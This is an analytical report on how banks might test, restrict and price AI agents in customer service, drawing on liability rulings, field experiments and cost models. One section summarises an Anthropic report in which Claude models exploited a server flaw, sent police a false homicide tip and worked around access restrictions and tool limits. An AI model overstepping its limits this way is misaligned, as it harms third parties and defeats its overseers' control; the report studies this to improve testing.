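The best test is to run the agent on the bank's own closed cases, without letting it change anything. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, recommends such tests in the Newsweek newsletter *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026). He worries most about an agent that "gets something wrong in a way that looks right". Closed cases can reveal such errors only if the recorded decisions were correct, so someone should check a sample of those decisions first.

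The bank also needs enough cases, because a short run without errors, such as Utah's first 250 renewals, proves little. To rule out an error rate above 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 cases without an error. That is feasible for fee refunds, but a small bank may not have 3,000 closed cases involving a rare kind of payment.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report of 9 October, gives examples of agents going wrong outside a simulation. The company's Claude models had:

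- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. The model claimed to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the instructions, which barred logins, new accounts,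 purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it marked as spam in the website's records, and it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal. It notified each agency, briefed the White House and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

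The report is Anthropic's account of its own products, and a list of incidents can't provide an error rate. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A bank's agent could do the same, even though banks usually give agents a few internal tools and not the open web. If its refund tool rejects anything above $50, an agent trying to refund $80 might make two refunds of $40. A test should therefore include requests that the agent can't properly complete, and the agent should pass only if it stops and calls a member of staff.

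Eleven and a half weeks passed between the false tip and the call to the police. The agent at the hypothetical bank's desk would handle about 27,000 requests in that time.

### Clerks make mistakes too

If a bank bars the agent from acting, clerks do the work, and they also make errors. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders refused to return their share, and an appeals court sided with Citibank two years later.

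In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to the Financial Times, two employees missed the mistake before a third noticed it 90 minutes later. The bank reversed the entry within hours because the money had never left its own books. The smaller mistake cost far more because that money had gone to other people.

Such stories don't show how often clerks err. Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, found in reviews of research that people make undetected mistakes in about 0.5% of simple mechanical actions, such as typing, and about 5% of more complex logical ones. A request that involves several such actions can therefore easily go wrong. Payment errors in the US food-benefit programme came to about 10.9% of the value of benefits in the 2024 fiscal year, but this includes applicants' mistakes as well as caseworkers'.

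Public cases can't show whether AI agents do better or worse than this in banks. Banks rarely have to publish errors they have corrected, whoever made them, and EU banks report major technology incidents to their supervisors, not the public. A lack of scandals about banks' agents is therefore weak evidence that they are reliable. Each bank has to compare its agent with its clerks by running both on the same closed cases. At the error rates assumed earlier, 1.5% for clerks and 2% for the agent, letting the agent act instead of a clerk adds 0.5 percentage points to the error rate.

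### Ranking five bank actions

The bank can rank actions by multiplying the number of errors in each by their average cost. The average depends on the share of errors the bank reverses in time. Suppose the bank reverses 40% of $800 payments sent again by mistake, at a cost of $20 each, and loses the full $800 on the other 60%. The average error then costs $488 (40% of $20 plus 60% of $800).

The table applies this method to five actions at the hypothetical bank, with a 2% error rate for each, or 20 errors per 1,000 actions. All the figures are assumptions, and the costs include a rough monetary estimate of the customer's inconvenience.

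| Action | Errors reversed in time | Cost if reversed in time | Cost otherwise | Average cost per error | Expected harm per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend a missing $800 payment | 40% | $20 | $800 | $488 | $9,760 |
| Change an address | 80% | $10 | $500 | $108 | $2,160 |
| Send a replacement card | 60% | $15 | $60 | $33 | $660 |
| Block a card | 90% | $20 | $100 | $28 | $560 |
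| Refund a $30 fee | 50% | $8 | $30 | $19 | $380 |

At the same error rate, resending payments does about 26 times as much harm as refunding fees. For resending payments to do no more harm than refunding fees, the agent would have to get fewer than 0.08% of payments wrong. To show that, the bank would need to run about 3,850 test cases without an error.

The top two places in the ranking could easily change. A typing mistake in an address costs little, but a thief who gets an address changed will choose an account worth robbing. If the average loss on an uncorrected address change were $2,500 instead of $500, the average address-change error would cost $508, and address changes would rank first.

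Card blocks are near the bottom of the table because it assumes that errors happen separately. At the service desk, the agent blocks a card only when a customer asks, so the number of requests limits the harm. An agent that monitors card payments has no such limit. If a fault made it block 5,000 cards in an hour, the harm would be $140,000 at $28 each, equal to that of 287 wrong payments. The total would probably be higher, because the bank couldn't answer 5,000 calls quickly enough to lift 90% of the blocks in time.

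## Testing what direct contact does to customers

An AI agent that can't refund, pay or block anything can still harm customers through what it tells them, for example by stating a rule that doesn't exist. *Courts to Companies*, from PYMNTS, points out that an invented policy looks real when it comes through the company's own support channel, so the customer has no reason to doubt it.

The agent might also give advice that the firm isn't licensed to give. Martin Dowdall, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, asked in a Reuters interview how well these systems know the person they are "talking" to. A customer who asks whether to move her pension into shares might not mention that she retires next year, and the agent might not ask.

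During a fraud check, a true answer can do harm. American banks are not allowed to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. In Britain, an employee who tips off a customer about such a report can go to prison. If a customer asks why his transfer is late, a more accurate agent is no safer, because the true reason may be the report.

Distress is easy to miss in text. A customer who writes that he "won't need the account much longer" may be moving abroad or may be suicidal, and instructions for closing the account help only in the first case. Even an agent that recognises the danger can do little to help if it can't transfer him to a person.

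### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the standard case on a firm's liability for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket's date of issue, even if they had already flown. But its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip.

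Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for the whole site, and that customers had no duty to check one part of it against another.

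Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to be accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on what it said. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the C$979.48 the tickets would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. That is a trivial sum for an airline, but if 500 customers had relied on the same answer and lost as much, the damages would have been about C$325,000.

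The decision is famous but has limited legal force, because a small claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* says the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from small claims court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step, since earlier law already dealt with people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms without producing them and told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. A bank with clear terms and good testing records might do better against a negligence claim.

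### Later rulings and complaints

Testing records might not have helped in a German case from May 2026. The chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website told visitors that the clinic's two managing directors, who appear on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither held that title. A consumer organisation sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims.

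The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) states that the clinic was responsible even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data. The court also noted how easily the clinic had reprogrammed the chatbot after the complaint, which showed that the clinic controlled it. However, the case concerned misleading advertising and led to an injunction rather than damages. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

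A warning that AI makes mistakes may do little to protect a firm from liability. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That defence would be weaker for a bank, because its chatbot describes the bank's own fees, while Google's summaries describe other people's websites.

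DLA Piper knew of no similar American ruling as of June, although plaintiffs have sued over chatbots that allegedly practised medicine or law without a licence. California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm.

Some firms honour a chatbot's mistaken offer without being sued. BMW Toronto's chatbot offered a car owner named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for a used X3. After an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot had mistaken the amount Giacomelli still owed on the car for the dealership's price, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026). The dealership honoured the offer once CBC News got in touch. It now leaves such deals to staff, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer*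 (2026). Keeping the AI away from customers wouldn't have prevented the employee's mistake, but a salesperson might have noticed that the price was about $5,000 too high.

### Customers who can't get past the chatbot

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected earlier complaints about bank chatbots. In 2022, about 37% of Americans used a bank's chatbot, and the ten largest commercial banks all had one, according to the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). Customers described being caught in "doom loops" of repeated, unhelpful answers. One tried to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due, made no progress after repeated exchanges with the virtual assistant, and expected a late fee. Another was told twice over chat that the bank would open a dispute and credit the account within 48 hours, but neither happened. It isn't clear whether software or staff typed those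 replies.

Complaints can't measure how often chatbots fail. At the time, much of the industry also used chatbots that followed fixed rules or keywords, and today's agents would understand many of the messages those chatbots couldn't. But better conversation doesn't help a customer whose problem only staff can solve, and a fluent agent may keep her talking for longer before she realises she needs them.

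Some laws already give customers the right to speak to a person. From 1 January, California will also require businesses to try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

Many customers would welcome that. Experts told Crosman (2026) that financial institutions still have work to do to make their chatbots credible (*Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?*). *Canadians embrace AI for banking questions, but human advice still wins* (Sandle, 2026) reports that Canadians use AI for banking questions but prefer human advice on important decisions. These preferences don't show whether chatbots harm customers, but a customer who distrusts a chatbot may ignore a correct warning from it.

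### AI callers and late borrowers

The best field evidence on direct contact in finance comes from debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2021 to 2023 from a large Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers. The AI spoke in a recognisably synthetic voice, followed scripts, and sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories, such as a promise to pay or a claim to have paid already.

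For the experiment, the lender took a random sample of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers handled half of them throughout. The AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, then human callers took over. The researchers measured repayments, discounted for delay, as a share of the overdue amount.

By day five, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less. After people took over the calls, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

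Debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less stayed with the AI. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above that threshold and found a gap of 9 points after about a month and 5 points after a year. The long-run gap was smallest for borrowers with good credit scores, who may have needed only a reminder.

On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was the AI rather than a person, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. This may explain why the AI did worse. Calls by inexperienced staff or at weekends also brought in less money at first, but those gaps closed within days, which suggests that contact with the AI did some lasting damage of its own. The comparison doesn't prove this, because even the less effective human calls worked much better than the AI's.

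A lender's loss doesn't necessarily harm its customers. Failing to persuade late borrowers did hurt them, because they paid an extra 0.1% a day and could no longer borrow from the company once they reached 90 days. But part of the human callers' success came from pressure. Until April 2022, they phoned borrowers' parents and colleagues much more often than the AI did. After the company stopped all such calls in the first days, the gap between human and AI callers through day four fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. A bank shouldn't want its AI to close the gap by frightening people.

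Language models may also be too generous to customers. In the simulations in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), models conceded too much to borrowers compared with human negotiators. Generous terms help a borrower only if the bank honours them, so an agent that negotiates needs firm limits on what it may offer.

### Selling loans with and without disclosure

An older experiment, *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), tested whether customers react differently when they know the caller is a machine. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from bots or people selling loan renewals. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the bot disclosed what it was before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

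The experiment didn't show that disclosure hurts customers, since someone who turns down a loan renewal may be better off. EU law requires disclosure that a bot is a bot unless this is obvious, even if staying quiet might increase sales. The size of the drop is also weak evidence of how customers would react today, because the bots followed tightly structured scripts and people in 2019 had little experience of capable AI.

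Newer tests use language models, but mostly outside finance. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a generative AI chatbot on an international retail platform raised sales by 16.3% without worsening return rates or ratings. The experiment compared the chatbot with no service at all, so the result supports using one when staff can't answer customers, but not replacing staff who can. *Selling in the Wild* itself randomly assigns live customers to a trained sales model, a general frontier model or human staff. On disclosure, researchers at the University of Cologne registered a field experiment, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), to test whether a different opening sentence makes customers more willing to engage with fully automated service calls. A bank could run the same kind of test on its own calls.

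A bank should be careful about training a sales agent on simulated customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulations with real conversations and payment records from a commercial matchmaking platform, where customers knew they were talking to an AI. The simulations overstated how well pressure tactics work. An agent tuned on simulations could become pushier than real customers will tolerate.

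Sales conversations also hide a conflict of interest. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that the model that answers a shopper's question also chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them. A customer who asks how to cover a large bill may get an honest answer about her overdraft or a pitch for a loan, and she may not be able to tell which.

### What customers gain

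Direct contact with an AI agent can save customers time. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant resolved requests in under two minutes, down from 11. The assistant worked around the clock in more than 35 languages. These are the company's own figures, and easy requests may account for much of the improvement. A year later, Klarna was hiring customer service staff again. According to MIT Sloan's *4 human financial services activities that AI can't do*, the AI had reportedly stuck to its script, handled nuances badly and frustrated customers. Both accounts can be true, since customers may want a quick automated answer about a payment date but prefer to discuss a dispute with a person.

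A less obvious advantage of direct contact is that it can help customers with limited English. The CFPB warned that older chatbots served these customers badly because customers often had to use the right phrase. Language models are far more flexible, and they can answer a Vietnamese speaker at a branch where nobody speaks Vietnamese. Prior approval works poorly in that case because the clerk can't read the reply, so the bank would have to test the agent in each language beforehand.

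People may also find it easier to admit money trouble to a machine. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people who believed a computer was interviewing them about their health were less afraid to disclose personal information than those who thought a person was in control. Choi and colleagues cite related research in which people minded less when a machine rather than a person saw them do something wrong. The same effect may explain why borrowers broke their promises to the AI more readily. A bank could therefore let the AI record what a customer says about her debts and have a member of staff agree the repayment plan with her.

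### One blocked account

Suppose a customer of the hypothetical bank finds her account blocked at 9 p.m. on a Thursday. Fraud software has stopped a $900 transfer to her new landlord, and the rent is due in the morning. The service desk reopens at 8 a.m., and one fraud officer works through the night. The times in the table assume that staff deal with her case first and need 12 minutes to handle it themselves or three minutes to review the AI's work.

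| | What she hears | Time until the account works | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal assistance** | A standard acknowledgement, then a clerk's call in the morning | 11 hours 12 minutes | The rent is late |
| **Prior approval** | The same acknowledgement, then an AI-written reply that a clerk has approved | 11 hours 3 minutes | The rent is late, or the clerk approves a wrong or indiscreet reply |
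| **Bounded autonomy** | An immediate reply confirming the block, then a call from the fraud officer | About 15 minutes | The agent promises a time it can't guarantee, or overlooks that she has no money for food |

Prior approval saves her only nine minutes, because she is mostly waiting for a person, not a draft. During the day, with a 20-minute queue, she would wait 23 minutes instead of 32.

The bank can shorten the night-time wait without letting the AI contact customers directly. Under internal assistance too, the AI can read incoming messages and alert the fraud officer to urgent ones, so the officer can phone her at about 9.15 p.m. She would lose only the immediate reply. This works only while few messages are urgent, because one officer can't call everybody.

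The conversation becomes riskier if the bank blocked the account because it suspects money laundering. An agent that can see this suspicion might reveal it, so the bank should not give the agent access to that information. The bank should also use the same wording for every block. If the agent normally gives a reason but doesn't give one to a launderer, the launderer can guess why.

### Which contact to restrict

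A restriction is easiest to justify where one sentence can do harm that a correction won't undo. The AI shouldn't discuss why the bank is investigating a customer, and personal investment advice should come from, or at least go through, a qualified person. Only staff should make offers or exceptions that commit the bank's money, but the AI can quote published terms from a checked source.

In debt collection, the evidence supports having a person contact borrowers who say they can't pay, and leaving simple reminders to the AI. The Chinese AI callers followed scripts, so a bank with a newer agent should repeat the comparison and track later payments as well as the first one. For loan sales, the bank should track complaints and missed repayments, because judging an agent on sales alone would reward it for persuading people who can't afford the loan.

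The case for keeping the AI away from customers in distress rests more on caution than on measured error rates. Illinois has banned AI from therapy for similar reasons, but a bank that offers no therapy still hears from distressed customers, because they write in about their accounts. It needs an agent that passes the case to a person at the first sign of distress, and someone available to take it.

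None of this evidence supports stopping the AI from giving a verified customer her balance, telling her where a transfer is or taking down the details of a dispute. The AI should give her a reference number only once the bank's system has recorded the dispute, so that she doesn't wait 48 hours for a case that nobody opened.

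## Working out what a restriction costs in productivity

Every request that the AI may not finish alone takes up staff time. At the hypothetical bank's desk, a clerk's 12 minutes cost $8. The cost of a restriction therefore depends largely on how much an AI tool can shorten those 12 minutes and how many requests an unrestricted agent would complete without the clerk. Researchers have measured the first effect in field studies, but most figures for the second come from companies describing their own products.

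### What assistance saves

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known measurement. It studied 5,172 chat-support staff at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. An AI tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only staff saw its output, and they could edit or ignore it. The tool ran on GPT-3, and most of the staff who received it got it between autumn 2020 and early 2021, so the data are much older than the paper.

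Access to the tool raised the number of problems each worker resolved per hour by 15%, from 1.97 to about 2.27. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved barely changed. The least skilled and least experienced workers gained the most, about 30%. The best workers became slightly faster, but their conversations became slightly worse.

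Managers decided who got the tool and when, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each worker's results changed after they got it with how results changed among workers who didn't have it. A randomised pilot with about 50 workers showed an effect in the same direction, but the researchers had no data on its control group and compared the pilot workers with other staff instead.

A larger and properly randomised experiment found a much smaller effect. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used data from Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, where 5,940 fairly new support staff handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds from an average of just under eight minutes. Customers gave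 slightly higher ratings, but they came back with the same problem within three days as often as before (38% of chats overall).

The time saving was small partly because staff used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have cut chat time by 4.1%, which is still small. The best-rated fifth of the staff did worse with the tool. Their ratings fell and more of their customers got in touch again, apparently because these staff spent longer in other chats before replying.

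The type of work probably explains much of the gap between 15% and 1%. The software company's chats lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent working out what was wrong, so a tool that suggested likely causes could save a lot of time. Alibaba's staff took 36 seconds on average to identify the problem and then followed standard procedures. A bank can estimate the most a search tool could save by timing how many of a clerk's 12 minutes go on searching for facts. If searching takes only one minute, the tool can't save 15% of the clerk's time.

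Both tools also wrote text that staff could send, so neither study measured internal assistance alone. Alibaba's staff could send a suggestion with one click, and they sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them first. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from staff approving the AI's answer instead of working one out. A tool that shows clerks only the payment record and the policy clause might save less time.

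Newer models may save more time, and companies report much larger savings. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes advisers at the cosmetics company who used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now type a prompt. This is plausible for a task that was almost entirely clicking, but the figure is the company's own and comes from an unregulated business.

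### What companies say autonomy saves

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff, according to Fortune (2024). The company expected this to improve profit by $40 million. By November 2025, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported. Yet customer service and operations cost Klarna $50 million in the third quarter of that year, up from $42 million a year earlier.

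That increase doesn't disprove the saving, because Klarna was growing fast. It had 114 million active users, 32% more than a year before, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. But a growing company can often spread its costs over more customers without any AI, and nobody outside Klarna can tell how much of the drop came from the chatbot. The "853 staff" figure is also hard to interpret. If the chatbot takes the simple questions, staff would have answered those faster than average, so the chatbot saves less staff time than the number of chats suggests.

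Klarna kept using AI to answer customers when it returned to hiring human staff, and added people for the cases the AI handled badly. In May 2025 the company ended a hiring freeze of about 18 months, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers had to know there would "be always a human if you want", as MIT Sloan reported. The change is sometimes described as the failure of autonomous AI, but it is bounded autonomy with more human support. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had laid off staff with institutional knowledge, and a firm needs those people for the cases its AI passes on.

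Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff said calls were rising. The union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

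The bank's own number doesn't seem to justify the cuts either. At 12 minutes each, 2,000 calls take 400 hours, roughly the weekly work of 11 people. To occupy 45 people, the calls would need to last about 50 minutes each. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, or counted work other than calls, but it withdrew the cuts within weeks. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and offered the 45 employees a choice of staying, moving to another role or leaving with a payout.

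A year later the same bank reported much more automation. Commonwealth Bank's *Full Year Results Briefing* (2026), from 12 August, states that virtual messaging now handles 86% of conversations "end to end". The bank expects the gross benefits of AI to double to A$400 million in the financial year to June 2027 and to exceed its AI investment, which implies that the benefits had not yet exceeded the investment.

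The 86% of conversations handled end to end could include some where the customer gave up on the chat and phoned the next day, so it doesn't show how many customers got what they needed. The A$400 million includes faster software engineering, extra revenue and lower costs, according to chief financial officer Alan Docherty, so it doesn't measure savings from autonomous customer service. Some of it comes from tools that assist staff, such as one that does routine work for business bankers. The bank reported 15% more lending per business banker over the year, but a strong market for business loans would also raise that figure.

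Alexander and Xiao warn that banks have no clear way to measure the return on their AI spending. Stories of failure aren't much better evidence. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) covers employers who changed their minds, but a report on rehiring leaves out employers that automated a task successfully.

### Comparing assistance with autonomy directly

The studies at the software company and Alibaba both compared staff who had an AI tool with staff who didn't. Neither tested how much more a bank would save by letting the AI finish the request, which is what the bank most needs to know. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did include AI working alone, but it covered performance in experiments, not the cost of running a service desk.

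Figures that compare the arrangements directly tend to be invented. McCambridge (2025), in *Generative AI finance use cases*, a post for the software company Dataiku, imagines a call centre that costs $110 million a year. It saves $25 million if AI only assists staff, $40 million if staff approve everything the AI proposes, and $90 million if the AI deals with most customers alone and auditors check its work overnight. McCambridge presents these figures as assumptions, and the example ends with the manager losing his job over one enormous error. The example is a useful reminder of what to count, but a bank can't use it to work out which arrangement is cheaper.

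A bank could run the missing experiment itself. It could take one type of request, such as disputed late fees, and randomly send half to clerks with an AI research tool and half to an agent working within limits, then compare staff minutes, errors and repeat contacts. Repeat contacts matter because at Alibaba, faster chats and happier customers didn't mean more problems got solved.

### Pricing the bank desk

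Until a bank has such results, it can work out which numbers its decision depends on. The inputs below are all assumptions, not figures from a real bank. The desk handles 10,000 requests a month at 12 minutes each. Staff err in 1% of cases and the agent in 2%. Let *L* be the average combined loss to the bank and the customer, in dollars, from an error that nobody corrects before it takes effect.

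Internal assistance is assumed to save 15% of staff time, which is slightly generous because resolving 15% more requests per hour shortens each one by only 13%. Prior approval is either the three-minute review used earlier, which catches 40% of the agent's errors, or the eight-minute review, which catches 80%. Under bounded autonomy, the agent resolves 80% of cases alone, and clerks later check 5% of those for three minutes each, early enough to correct any errors they catch.

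Under bounded autonomy, clerks spend 400 hours on the 2,000 cases that the agent passes to them ($16,000) and 20 hours checking 400 of the 8,000 cases that the agent handles ($800). The agent gets 160 of those 8,000 cases wrong. Eight of the errors are in the checked cases, and the clerks catch 3.2 of them on average, which leaves 156.8. The clerks make 20 errors in the cases they handle themselves, bringing the total to 176.8.

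| | Monthly cost if the agent errs in 2% of cases | Monthly cost if the agent errs in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal assistance** | $68,000 + 100*L* | $68,000 + 100*L* |
| **Prior approval, three-minute review** | $20,000 + 120*L* | $20,000 + 600*L* |
| **Prior approval, eight-minute review** | $53,333 + 40*L* | $53,333 + 200*L* |
| **Bounded autonomy** | $16,800 + 176.8*L* | $16,800 + 804*L* |

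With a 2% error rate, bounded autonomy is cheapest as long as an error costs less than about $56. The quick review needs $3,200 more in staff time and lets through 56.8 fewer errors, or about $56 per error prevented. The careful review costs a further $33,333 and prevents another 80 errors, or about $417 each, so it is cheapest when an error costs more than that.

Internal assistance isn't the cheapest option at any value of *L*. It uses more staff time than the careful review and still lets through more errors, because the clerks make 100 mistakes of their own. To be the cheapest at some value of *L*, the tool would have to save about 65% of staff time, just above what L'Oréal claims and far above what either field study measured. With Alibaba's 1.1% saving, internal assistance would cost $79,120 before the cost of errors, almost as much as having no AI.

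This result assumes that the careful eight-minute review catches more errors than the three-minute one, but the evidence that longer reviews catch more errors is weak. If the longer review caught no more, the bank would drop it, and internal assistance would then be the cheapest option for errors that cost more than $2,400 each.

The $56 boundary is also fragile, because the formulas rest on assumptions that favor prior approval. They assume the agent can prepare all 10,000 cases for review, although under bounded autonomy it can finish only 8,000. If clerks had to handle the other 2,000 from scratch under prior approval too, the quick review would cost $32,000 + 116*L*, and bounded autonomy would stay cheaper up to $250 per error. Clerks also have to redo the cases they refuse. If they wrongly refused 8% of correct outputs, as volunteers did with the plain approval prompt, that alone would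 raise the boundary from $56 to about $200. Neither change helps internal assistance, and the first leaves the $417 boundary unchanged.

The table leaves out full autonomy because the agent can't resolve every case. If it could, with the same 2% error rate, the bank would pay nothing for staff and 200*L* for errors, making full autonomy the cheapest option for *L* up to $250. But the cases an agent can't finish within its limits are usually the ones it would get wrong most often.

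### A less reliable agent

Suppose instead that the agent errs in 10% of cases. The quick review now lets through 600 errors a month, and bounded autonomy lets through 804. Bounded autonomy is cheapest only if each error costs less than about $16. The quick review is cheapest from there to $83, and the careful review from $83 to $147. Above $147, internal assistance is cheapest, because its clerks still make only 100 errors a month while the careful review lets through 200.

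The boundaries don't depend on how many requests the bank receives, so they apply to each type of action separately, provided that each takes about the same time to handle. The average losses below are those assumed earlier for the five bank actions.

| Action | Average cost per error | Cheapest if the agent errs in 2% of cases | Cheapest if the agent errs in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a $30 fee | $19 | Bounded autonomy | Three-minute review |
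| Block a card | $28 | Bounded autonomy | Three-minute review |
| Send a replacement card | $33 | Bounded autonomy | Three-minute review |
| Change an address | $108 | Three-minute review | Eight-minute review |
| Resend a missing $800 payment | $488 | Eight-minute review | Internal assistance |

Internal assistance is the cheapest option in only one of the ten entries, which combines the most expensive error with the worse agent. However much an error costs, a restriction that makes clerks do the work prevents losses only if they make fewer errors than would remain after a review of the agent's work. The careful review misses a fifth of the agent's errors, so internal assistance can be cheapest only if the agent errs more than five times as often as the clerks. With a clerk error rate of 1%, the agent's must be above 5%.

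A bank can apply the same rule to its own figures. If its clerks err in 3% of cases, which is possible for multi-step requests, the agent would have to be wrong more than 15% of the time, and few banks would put such an agent on a service desk in any role.

### When staff copy the errors

The calculation so far assumes that the clerks notice every false fact and bad suggestion the tool gives them, so their error rate stays at 1% however bad the agent is. If they instead copy half of the agent's errors, then at a 10% agent error rate they pass on 500 of its 1,000 errors and add 100 of their own. Internal assistance then costs $68,000 + 600*L*. The quick review lets through the same 600 errors for $48,000 less, so internal assistance no longer has an advantage at any value of *L*.

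Internal assistance loses its advantage with much less copying than that. The careful review lets through 200 errors and the clerks already make 100 themselves, so they can copy at most 100 more, a tenth of the agent's mistakes. At Alibaba, staff sent the AI's suggestions unedited in about a fifth of chats, though many of them will have read the text first and found nothing to change. If a bank's clerks pasted at that rate without reading, they would pass on roughly 200 of the agent's errors a month, twice that limit.

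The restriction is therefore worth the lost productivity when errors are expensive, the agent is much less reliable than the staff, and the staff reach their own answers. These conditions conflict. Clerks will probably stop trusting an agent that is wrong one time in ten, which protects customers but removes the time saving. As the agent improves, clerks have more reason to copy its answers, and the bank has less reason to forbid it from acting.

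### Costs that the formulas leave out

Customers wait longer when a person has to handle every request. If the bank values each customer's wait at $1, internal assistance adds $10,000 a month to the bill. Bounded autonomy adds only $2,000, because 8,000 customers get an immediate answer. A dollar may be too much for a balance query, but it is far too little for a customer whose card is blocked the night before the rent is due.

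A restriction can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone. If errors cost $200 each and the agent is wrong in 10% of cases, internal assistance is the right choice, at $88,000 a month. If the supplier then cuts the error rate to 2%, the quick review would cost $44,000 a month, and the bank loses the $44,000 difference every month until it notices. The best score on the banking benchmark roughly doubled in nine months, so such an improvement could happen between two annual reviews. Running the agent on closed cases would reveal the improvement without letting the agent act, but would not show how real customers respond to it.

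One advantage of assistance is that the staff learn too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the software company's tool went down, workers who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. They also found that the best workers followed the tool's suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. The researchers saw a longer-term risk that future versions of the AI will have fewer original answers from these workers to learn from.

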